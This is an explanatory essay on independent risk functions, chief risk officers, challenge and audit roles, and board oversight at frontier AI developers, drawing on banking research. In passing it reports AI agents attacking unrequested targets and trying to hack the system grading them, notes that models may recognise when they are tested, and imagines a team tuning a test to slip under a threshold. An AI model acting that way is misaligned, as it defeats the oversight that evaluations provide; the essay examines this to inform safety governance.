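# Independent risk functions inside AI companies: executive risk officers, central risk teams and risk reporting to the board

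## Why companies separate taking risks from checking them

An independent risk function is a group of people inside a company who check the risks the company takes but do not run the business that creates them. Large banks have had such groups for years. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, came to the idea much later.

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in a week. The team that built it has tested whether it could help someone write malicious software or make a biological weapon, added safeguards, and judged the result safe. Someone now has to decide whether that judgement is good enough. The company has good reason to ask the team first, because the team knows the model best. But the team has also worked towards this release for months, chose many of the tests itself, and will have to do the extra work if anyone finds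 a fault. Under these conditions, even a team acting in good faith can stop looking for problems a little too early.

The same worry applies to the executives above the team. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that senior managers who have no separate expert to advise and challenge them will probably put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety. They add that people at each level of a company have reasons to pass good news upward and hold bad news back, so those at the top may see only a small part of what they need. A checker outside the team has no launch date to meet and can report bad news to the top by a separate route. This basic case for separation depends on the checker being free of the pressures that act on everyone else.

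### Who decides in a company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the broad strategy and oversees how the company carries it out. The chief executive runs the company day to day. The executives just below, called senior management, each lead a part of the company, such as research, products or finance. Someone at this level normally decides whether to release a model. That person is the risk owner, meaning the person who decides how to handle a particular risk and is accountable for the result.

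Campos and colleagues treat the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions and has the specific task of thinking about the longer term. But most directors have other jobs and meet only occasionally, so they depend largely on management for what they know.

Some frontier AI developers depart from this pattern. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releasing new models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). If so, directors there make a decision that directors elsewhere would only oversee. According to Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of its board and advises it. After reading the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely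 run the company through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the share sale will bring new pressure for profit. To judge how well a board works as the last check on a release, an outsider therefore has to know who picks the directors, who can overrule them and what they get to see.

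### What a release has to satisfy

Whoever checks the team's judgement needs a standard to check it against. For frontier AI developers, that is usually the safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists five parts: the risks the developer has identified, the thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards, how the developer will test for those thresholds, the safeguards themselves, and the governance that keeps the company to its own policy. The wording on governance is looser than on the other parts. A framework "may list" the company's commitments on internal compliance, and only "to the extent feasible".

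Risk tolerance is the most risk a company says it will accept. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The rule for release decisions is that a company releases a model only if the residual risk is within its tolerance.

Suppose that without safeguards a model would create a 4% chance per year of a cyberattack costing more than $500 million, and that the company will tolerate 2%. If the safeguards stop three quarters of such attacks, the residual risk is 1% and the company can release the model. If they stop only a quarter, the residual risk is 3%, which is too high for release. The decision depends on an estimate of how well the safeguards work, and the difficulty is that the people best placed to make that estimate also built the safeguards.

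Campos and colleagues want developers to write down their risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a probability attached, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company would then turn the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair would match a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, with the level of safeguards that score requires. If the company could not reach that level, it would have to pause development.

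Other industries have tolerances of this kind, though the companies do not choose them. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at less than one per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in their sense. Companies set tolerances implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and outsiders mostly could not tell what those tolerances were.

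The same paper concedes that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk under a given tolerance. This seems to strengthen the argument for a separate checker. Estimates of a model's residual risk now rest heavily on judgement, so it matters more who makes them than it would if the risk could be measured directly. A developer without outside supervision may set the tolerance, run the tests and judge the result itself.

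### How banks came to appoint chief risk officers

James Lam became chief risk officer of GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in 1993. *Organizational responses to risk* (2009) reports wide agreement that he was the first to hold the title formally. Lam modelled the role on the chief information officer, who manages information across a whole company. The new role covered credit risk, market risk and insurance, which a company might previously have left to separate specialists.

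According to Insurance Business' *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom*, Lam was responsible for risk management, back-office operations and wider business strategy. His job did not strictly separate checking the business from running it, so the title predates the insistence on independence.

A number of large companies created the post or something like it over the following decade. The 2005 chapter treats these officers partly as a new occupation, competing for precedence with internal auditors, insurance specialists and credit controllers. The popularity of the post does not by itself show that it solves a problem, since an occupation can spread partly or wholly because its members promote it well.

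The financial crisis of 2008 led supervisors to expect banks to have an independent risk function, which had previously been a matter of fashion. In October 2010 the Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, issued principles to address what Basel Committee (2010) called "fundamental deficiencies in bank corporate governance" that the crisis had exposed. The first principle, reprinted in IIA's *Basel publiceert 14 principes voor het verbeteren van corporate governance*, makes the board responsible for the bank overall, including its risk strategy, and for overseeing senior management. The Basel Committee's *Principles for enhancing corporate governance* (2010) also focuses on an independent risk management function, including a chief risk officer or equivalent.

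These principles were guidance for supervisors and banks. In the United States, the requirement came with the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014), a rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis. From January 2015, every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets had to employ a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. Some commenters on the draft wanted to leave the appointment to each company, but the Federal Reserve answered that banks of this size and complexity needed one designated executive in charge of the risk management framework.

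Commenters' second, more fundamental objection was that business units had the primary role in managing their own risks, and that the chief risk officer worked with and through them. The draft had given the officer direct oversight of a list of tasks, including managing risk exposures. The Federal Reserve dropped the word "direct" but kept the officer responsible for making sure the tasks were done. Even in banking, where the post is oldest, the regulator had to adjust the line between making sure others manage a risk and managing it oneself.

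Congress wanted stricter standards for large banks because the failure of one can damage the whole financial system, and a bank's own managers have too little reason to take that damage into account. AI developers may have even less reason to consider the harm they could cause to others. A bank that misjudges its loans at least loses its own money first. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that if a terrorist uses an AI system to develop a biological weapon, the harm falls on society at large. A risk function copied from a bank could therefore end up protecting the developer's finances and reputation rather than the public.

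### How the idea reached AI

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made much of the early case for this separation in 2023. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that developers should adopt existing good practice from other industries before inventing their own. It proposed an internal audit team that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board independently of management. Schuett thought such a team could find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to go to. Schuett also acknowledged that the team slows things down, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people in it. In a separate article, Schuett applied the three lines model to AI companies. This model divides the work between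 those who run the business, those who advise and challenge them, and those who audit.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. Of the 38 who answered the question about chief risk officers, 78.9% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have one. Among the 37 who rated a permanent board committee to oversee risk management, 81.1% supported it.

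The experts agreed with nearly every practice on the list. Average support was 85.2%, and both ideas fell slightly below that. Enterprise risk management, the practice of managing risk across a whole company under one framework, had much less support. Only 56.9% agreed with it, and a quarter answered that they did not know, the highest share for any item. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the results may not represent experts in general. Still, they suggest that in 2023 many people who knew AI safety well had no settled view of how companies ordinarily manage risk.

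Governments took up part of the idea the next year. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, 2024), and others had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to develop and deploy models only if they assess that residual risks would stay below set thresholds, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to keep internal accountability and governance frameworks under review, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The commitments come no closer than this to requiring an independent risk function, and a company could meet them by giving every role to the team that builds the model.

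In 2025, Campos and colleagues noted that AI companies' safety frameworks generally did not build on the risk management literature. They proposed a framework with four parts: identifying risks, analysing them against a risk tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. The governance part separates the senior managers who make risk decisions from the people who advise and challenge them. It includes a senior executive, often called a chief risk officer, who is responsible for the risk management process but owns none of the risks. A central risk function supports this officer, tracks risks across the company, and prepares information for senior management and the board.

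Campos and colleagues also recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, partly to avoid the commercial pressure that builds up around a release date. On that view, the company in the opening example is acting very late if the first serious challenge comes a week before launch.

The literature has moved faster than practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found that emerging safety practices were often out of line with established risk management, and sometimes undermined it. The paper defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, whereas a general management standard would define it by effects on an organisation's objectives. The paper's definition is probably the better starting point for an AI developer, because the harm would fall on people.

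A developer that accepts the case for separation still has most of the design work to do. It has to decide what a chief risk officer needs to be effective, because a promise of "sufficient resources" doesn't specify a budget or any power to delay a release. It also has to decide how a central team should gather risk information from across the company and get it to the board before the bad news is filtered out in the way Campos and colleagues describe. Finally, it has to decide whether the officer advises on risk decisions or owns them. The 2023 survey defined a chief risk officer as a senior executive "responsible for risk management", which could describe someone who makes the risk decisions or someone who only questions them. Campos and colleagues allow only the second role. But an officer who can stop a launch by objecting is in effect making part of the decision, and without that power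 the officer depends on others listening.

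## Owning a risk, advising on it, challenging it and auditing it

A company can give its risk officer more influence than an adviser has without letting the officer make the decision. It can require the decision-maker to answer the officer's objections, and can send unresolved disputes to someone more senior. Job titles are a poor guide to these roles. A "head of safety" might own a risk, advise on it, challenge how others handle it, or do several of these.

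### The four roles

The risk owner can release the model, delay it, add safeguards or drop it, and remains accountable for work delegated to others. If engineers ship a feature without the owner's permission, the owner has lost control of the risk, and the remedy is ordinary management discipline.

An adviser decides only what to recommend, and is accountable for whether the recommendation was sound and timely. Nothing further happens if the owner ignores it, and the owner doesn't have to give a reason or even reply.

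A challenger decides whether to object and is accountable for objecting when the evidence calls for it, so one who notices a weak test and keeps quiet has failed at the job. If the owner ignores the objection, the disagreement is escalated, meaning it goes to a higher level under a rule set beforehand. The owner still makes the original decision, which may well stand despite the objection.

An internal auditor decides what to examine and what to conclude about it. The auditor answers to the board for those conclusions and takes no part in release decisions. If managers ignore a finding, the auditor tells the board, which can order them to act on it.

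Advice and challenge can sound identical in a meeting, but rejected advice may go unrecorded. A challenge puts on record an objection, a reply and, if the two sides still disagree, a decision by a named senior person, who cannot later claim not to have known about the risk. For this to work, the company must decide how long the risk owner has to reply, who hears the dispute, and whether the launch waits in the meantime. If the launch can go ahead, the owner can get its way by delaying its reply. If the launch must wait until the challenger is satisfied, the challenger has a veto. A short fixed delay followed by a decision from the chief executive would avoid both problems.

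*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and rated advice and challenge separately. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee but 50% for challenge. No company scored above 50% on challenge, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. The scores rest on the researchers' reading of published documents, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

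### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), the auditing profession's main advocate, created the three lines model by revising an older version called the three lines of defence. In the model, a governing body, usually the board, delegates running the organisation to management and oversees an independent audit team. The first line provides the products and manages their risks, the second contributes expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and the third is internal audit. All three lines work at the same time, despite their numbering.

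In the three lines model, the second line covers both advice and challenge. A company could staff its second line entirely with advisers whose advice nobody has to respond to, and still say it has three lines.

The IIA also puts the second line inside management. Second-line staff help managers make decisions, so they are "never fully independent from management", even if the chief risk officer reports directly to the board. Only internal audit is fully independent of management. The board hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head of audit without managers present. Auditors have unrestricted access to people and records, make no management decisions, and do not give assurance on any activity they run or recently ran.

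Schuett applies the model to an AI company and puts research and product development in the first line. Responsibility starts with project leads and rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives, because that can dilute it. The second line consists mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, and the chief risk officer is accountable for the whole risk management process. Lawyers are in the first line if they have to make sure the company complies with the law, and in the second if they only write opinions for someone else.

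Schuett would generally not give second-line work to a company's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. Schuett found that large technology companies already had internal auditors, who form the third line, but that these auditors paid little attention to the harm AI might do to society. Smaller AI labs usually had no internal auditors.

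### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibilities in a similar way. Signing the code is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on such models from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

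Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers responsibility for "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories promise to define four responsibilities and allocate them across the company, from the board down to operational teams. A company that follows the allocation below, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have kept this promise.

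| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and keeping watch on it, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run that business |
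| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

Under the strictest rule, the executive who monitors systemic risk "must not also be responsible" for core business that may produce it, such as research or product development. Small and medium-sized companies have a lighter version without this rule. Larger companies could in principle depart from the allocation and argue that they have met the commitment another way, but they would lose the benefit of the presumption.

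Under Measure 8.2, management bodies must ensure that people with these responsibilities get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, though it sets no amounts. Including computing power is useful because testing a frontier model can take a lot of it, and the research division wants the same machines.

Challenge gets much less attention than monitoring. Measure 8.3, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions" as one example of a healthy risk culture. Neither that example nor the four responsibilities requires a risk owner to answer an objection. A developer could appoint a properly separate chief risk officer, let the officer monitor everything, and still treat every objection as advice.

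### A model near a biological threshold

Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar threshold. The hypothetical developer treats a score of 60% on a set of laboratory questions as the warning sign.

Eight weeks before the planned launch, the evaluators test the model and it scores 57%. They report the score and note that they had only a week for testing and did not give the model any specialist software, which might have raised the result. The evaluators are responsible for the quality of the measurement and have no say over the launch.

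The head of product owns the risk and at first reads 57% as a pass. The central risk team objects in writing that a three-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the test. Because this is a challenge, the head of product must reply, and does so by accepting the point. The company will treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI reports having done the same with models when it could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold.

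The safeguards builders now add a filter for dangerous biology questions. In their own tests, it stops 95% of attempts. The evaluators, who had no part in building it, spend two weeks attacking it and find a way to disguise questions that gets past it a third of the time. The head of product delegated building the filter but is still accountable for whether it is good enough.

The central risk team concludes that the residual risk exceeds the company's tolerance and asks to delay the launch by a month. The head of product refuses, arguing that few attackers would find the trick and that monitoring would catch those who did. If the central risk team could only advise, that refusal would be final. Under the company's challenge rule, the executive risk officer (the post banks call chief risk officer) takes the dispute to the chief executive, who has five days to decide and give reasons. The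 chief executive sides with the head of product. The officer still believes the launch would breach the tolerance the board approved, so under the rule the dispute goes to the board risk committee.

The directors read the objection and the replies, ask the evaluators how sure they are of the one-third figure, and order the delay without rerunning the tests. They have made part of the decision, so they share responsibility for how it turns out.

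Internal audit takes no part in any of this, because auditors who had approved the launch would later be reviewing their own decision. Six months later, the auditors include the launch in their sample. They check whether the central risk team saw the full test results, whether the replies came on time, and whether the filter in the product is the one the evaluators attacked. They find that engineers replaced the filter after launch without a new test, and they report this to the board.

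The whole sequence depends on the evaluators' first report. If they had written only "57%, below the threshold", the central risk team would have had little to challenge.

### Designing internal audit for an AI company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three options for what auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, for instance whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft. The third is governance, including who can approve a release, who can override a safeguard, and whether escalation works.

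Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it is the most expensive option and the most likely to delay releases. Its results also go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but on their own they could miss a dangerous model at a company whose committees are all in good order.

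Conventional annual audits are poorly suited to AI companies. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. They recommend auditing different things at different intervals.

An outside audit firm is easier to trust as independent, but the company has to show it sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The company could then show the most sensitive technical information to only a few people, under time limits or in a secure room. This seems a sensible compromise, but it is still only a proposal. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on internal audit, seven got zero, and the highest score, Microsoft's, was 50%.

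### Hard cases

Many safety teams build safeguards and then assess them. These teams know the safeguards best, and their tests are useful. But they are doing the risk owner's work, so their assessment is the owner's evidence, and someone else has to judge whether it is good enough. The IIA bars auditors from assessing their own recent work but sets no equivalent rule for the second line. A small lab where only two or three people understand a given safeguard might have to borrow a reviewer from another team or hire one from outside.

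An evaluation team inside the research division is harder to classify. The evaluators may not have built anything they test, but the head of research probably sets their budget and wants the model released. Under the European code, an executive outside research would be responsible for risk assessments. Researchers could presumably still run the tests, as long as they could not alter or withhold the results.

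In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the head of safety's role. Under the code's allocation, such an executive could own systemic risks but not monitor them, so OpenAI would need someone else to do the monitoring. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, might have been a candidate. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists.

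OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group receives a report on what a new model can do and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

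By the definitions above, the group is mainly an adviser. Company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. But the framework doesn't require leadership to answer a recommendation it rejects, or to pass the disagreement to the board. The group's one real decision-making power is to settle whether a borderline model falls under the framework. Because its members are safety leaders, some of them may be judging safeguards that their own teams built.

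People in a challenge role must also be able to disagree without fearing for their jobs. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* described a workplace where they had been able to disagree openly, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is disputed, but if they are right about the effect on colleagues, a written right to object would not help much.

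It is hard to tell whether the Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, advises or decides. The board is a committee of senior managers, separate from the company's board of directors, and it oversees safety protocols, compliance and incident response. Aletihad lists four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. None of these posts involves running research or products, which counts in favour of the committee's independence.

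Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for having a risk committee within management but 50% for challenge, judging that the committee "plausibly advises and challenges management". Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 develop its framework. The committee can be the challenger if it only reviews other people's decisions, but if it approves releases, its members own the risk and G42 needs someone else to challenge them. Similarly, a committee that runs the response to a serious incident is an owner in the European code's terms, while one that checks how others run it is not.

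Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer poses a similar puzzle, since Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them.

### Do the lines hold?

Critics of the three lines model argue that the lines blur in practice and that each one relies on the others. In 2013 the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after a run of scandals, concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, accountability had been diluted and much of the work had turned into box-ticking. It also found that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the front line effectively.

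The three lines let more dangerous flaws through when they rely on each other's work. Suppose each line misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in a thousand gets past all three. But if the central risk team and the auditors both work from the evaluators' report without checking the evidence behind it, they also miss any flaw the report misses, and the share that gets past all three is closer to one in ten. Having three lines may even make things worse if product managers take less care because they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes.

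Defenders reply that the model describes roles, and that companies go wrong when they treat it as an organisation chart. Chartered IIA's *Explained* presents the 2020 version as more realistic, because some organisations need to blend the first two lines while others keep them apart. Grant Thornton's *What the new three lines model means for internal audit* acknowledges that the revision deliberately blurs those lines to suit more sizes and kinds of organisation. The IIA also insists that first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk whatever anyone else does, which responds directly to the worry about product managers taking less care.

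The IIA's newer version of the model permits more blending of responsibilities. This deals well with the complaint that the old model was too rigid, but seven years earlier the Commission had found nearly the opposite problem, that responsibilities were blurred. More blending may suit a small firm with modest risks, but the European code's stricter separation looks like the better starting point for a frontier AI developer. A central risk team would also need enough access and expertise to rerun some of the tests, because separation alone would not stop it from relying on a single report.

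## Does an independent risk function reduce risk?

A central risk team costs money and can slow a release, so a developer needs some reason to think the team will lower the risk. The case for having one depends on five premises:

1. People who gain from a release tend to understate its risk.
2. An assessor who does not gain from the release is less biased.
3. The assessor can know enough about the model to judge it.
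4. The assessor's judgement changes what the company does.
5. Having an assessor does not make the risk owners more reckless.

Product managers can cancel the benefit of independent review if they become less careful because someone else is checking. For example, if reviewers catch half of the dangerous flaws that reach them, but product managers let through twice as many as before, the company is no safer than it was without reviewers.

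### Does a stake in the outcome distort the estimate?

*Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking* describes an experiment in which bank loan officers assessed loans under different pay schemes. They rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than when they were paid for how the loans performed. The pay scheme must therefore have changed their estimates of the risk itself, and it did so even for officers with many years of experience. A senior manager who sees only those estimates would have no easy way to correct them.

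Pride can also discourage people from reporting bad news. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) cites work by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, in which loan officers who had dealt with the same borrower in earlier years were reluctant to report bad news because it would reflect poorly on their past decisions. Rotating officers between borrowers helped.

Evidence from AI companies is limited to scattered examples. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used them. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still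 agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

Anthropic's next report drew a similar response. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements could come from a company going easy on itself or from honest people working quickly on a hard question, and two reviews of one company aren't enough to tell which. The loan officer experiment is much better evidence for the general tendency.

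### A bank that gave risky loans a second assessor

The best evidence that a second assessor helps comes from Berg (2015). The working paper version describes a large European bank whose loan officers could approve ordinary mortgages alone but had to send riskier ones to a risk manager. A computer sorted applications by the borrower's credit rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and by the loan's size relative to the home's value. The loan officers' pay depended on how much they lent. The risk managers earned a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted.

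Berg had data on 76,372 loan applications from February 2008 to September 2011, of which 11% needed a risk manager's approval. The bank sent its riskier applications to risk managers, and the loans they approved defaulted slightly more often within two years than the others (3.18% against 2.81%). Those rates don't show whether the risk managers reduced defaults, so Berg needed to compare similar loans with and without a risk manager.

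One such comparison comes from May 2009, when the bank changed its rules and began sending several more categories of mortgage to its risk managers. Berg tracked how defaults in those categories changed relative to the rest. The odds of default fell by almost 60%, and adjusting for borrower, loan and region characteristics made little difference.

Berg also looked at loans on either side of the new cut-off. Among people borrowing 90–100% of their home's value, those with a rating of 6 now needed a risk manager's approval and those with a rating of 5 did not. The default rate was 4.36% at a rating of 5 and 2.54% at a rating of 6, even though borrowers with the worse rating, 6, would be expected to default more often. After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that involving risk managers cut the odds of default by 66%.

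Loan officers sometimes changed the figures they had entered so that an application would escape review. Berg used the original entries to correct for this, and the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. An AI team could do something similar by adjusting a test until the model's score falls just under a threshold.

The bank also granted loans less often when risk managers reviewed the application, in 28% of cases compared with 43% otherwise. Lending less does not alone explain the lower default rate, because rejecting applicants at random would have left that rate unchanged.

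It is less clear how much money the risk managers saved. Berg puts the two-year default rate of the loans they rejected at 15%, but the formula in the working paper gives 10%. If the rate was 10% and the bank lost roughly 30% of each defaulted loan, defaults would have cost it about 1.5% a year on those loans, more than its margin of about 1%. The risk managers probably still saved the bank money, but less than Berg's figure implies.

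These risk managers had a reason to reject too many loans, because they gained nothing from a loan that went well and took the blame for one that went badly. The bank limited this through an implicit understanding that they would accept a certain share, and they accepted about 80%. Berg links the result to a theory by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, in which an organisation makes better decisions when it gives two people opposing goals and lets them argue, as a court does with prosecution and defence.

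If that theory is right, the second premise is stronger than necessary. The assessor can be biased, as long as the bias opposes the risk owner's. A developer would then have to pay attention to how it rewards its risk staff and whom it blames when a model causes harm. Bonuses that depend on launching on time, for example, would give the risk team the same bias as the risk owner.

### Can the assessor know enough?

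In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers with the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate "doesn't know more" than the other side but has different incentives. The bank's risk managers knew less than the loan officers in some respects, since they never spoke to the borrowers and worked from electronic documents, emails and phone calls. One risk manager turned down a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it obviously needed. The loan officer could have noticed this too, but had a reason to overlook it.

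Berg checked whether the risk managers' effect could be explained by greater experience. If so, it should have been largest for inexperienced loan officers, but it was about the same for experienced and inexperienced ones.

An assessor with little inside knowledge can easily judge a mortgage. The file contains the applicant's income, the price of the home and an appraisal, and banks have seen enough defaults to know roughly how well each predicts one. A new AI model has no equivalent file. Its builders know what went into the training data, which strange behaviours appeared during development, and which tests they tried before choosing the ones in the safety report.

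An assessor who sees only the finished model misses much of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them.

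Apollo, which evaluates AI models for safety, cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a swarm of AI agents in this incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

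More access helps, but the builders themselves may not know what the evidence means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. In a case like this, the builders' advantage is smaller, because an outsider given the same facts might interpret them equally well.

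An outsider can also bring knowledge the builders lack. When METR criticized Anthropic's survey, it drew on its earlier research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A central risk team could hire people with similar skills in statistics and test design, who would be well qualified to judge whether a safety report's evidence supports its conclusion. Discovering a danger the builders had not thought of would be much harder and would probably require people who have trained models themselves.

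### Does anyone act on the judgement?

The risk managers in Berg's study made the final decision on every application they received, so they effectively had a veto. The study shows what can happen when the assessor can refuse an application. It doesn't show that risk managers would have had the same effect if they could only give advice or raise objections with the chief executive.

Berg suggests that a devil's advocate can work mostly by being there. The Church rarely rejected a candidate for sainthood, because the people proposing candidates knew that someone would examine their case. Loan officers may likewise have brought better applications once they expected a review. But the threat of review probably wouldn't work for long if everyone knew that the reviewer was always overruled.

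In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at 74 large American bank holding companies. The index combined five measures, including whether the chief risk officer sat on the executive board. Banks that scored higher in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the mortgage securities central to the crisis and had a smaller share of bad loans during it. The version published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2013, which covers 1995 to 2010, found that a higher score was followed by a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets.

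These results are encouraging, but no one assigned strong risk functions to some banks and weak ones to others. A bank with cautious directors might both build a strong risk department and make safer loans, so the department itself may have done little to reduce risk. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, notes that the limited evidence suggests a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk function is. Measuring the index before the outcome doesn't solve this problem, because the directors' caution also came before the outcome.

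Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whether the chief risk officer's reporting line was related to American banks' profits and to their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

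The sample is too small to make this a strong argument for a direct line to the board. Aebi and colleagues had reporting-line data for 85 banks, but the risk officer reported to the board at only seven and to the chief executive at six. One or two unusual banks could account for much of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no valid statistical method for ruling out some other feature of these banks as the cause.

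Aebi and colleagues studied other arrangements at 372 banks and found much less benefit. Banks with a chief risk officer on the executive board and banks without one both lost about 38% of their share value on average. A dedicated risk committee made no significant difference to returns either. Banks with more independent directors did somewhat worse, if anything. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed for shareholder profit before the crisis and so took risks that later turned out badly. If so, independence from management did little good because the independent directors wanted the same thing as the managers.

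An AI company can also take an assessor's criticism seriously without changing a decision about a model. After reviewing the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, so the review came too late to affect the launch.

### Does a checker make other people careless?

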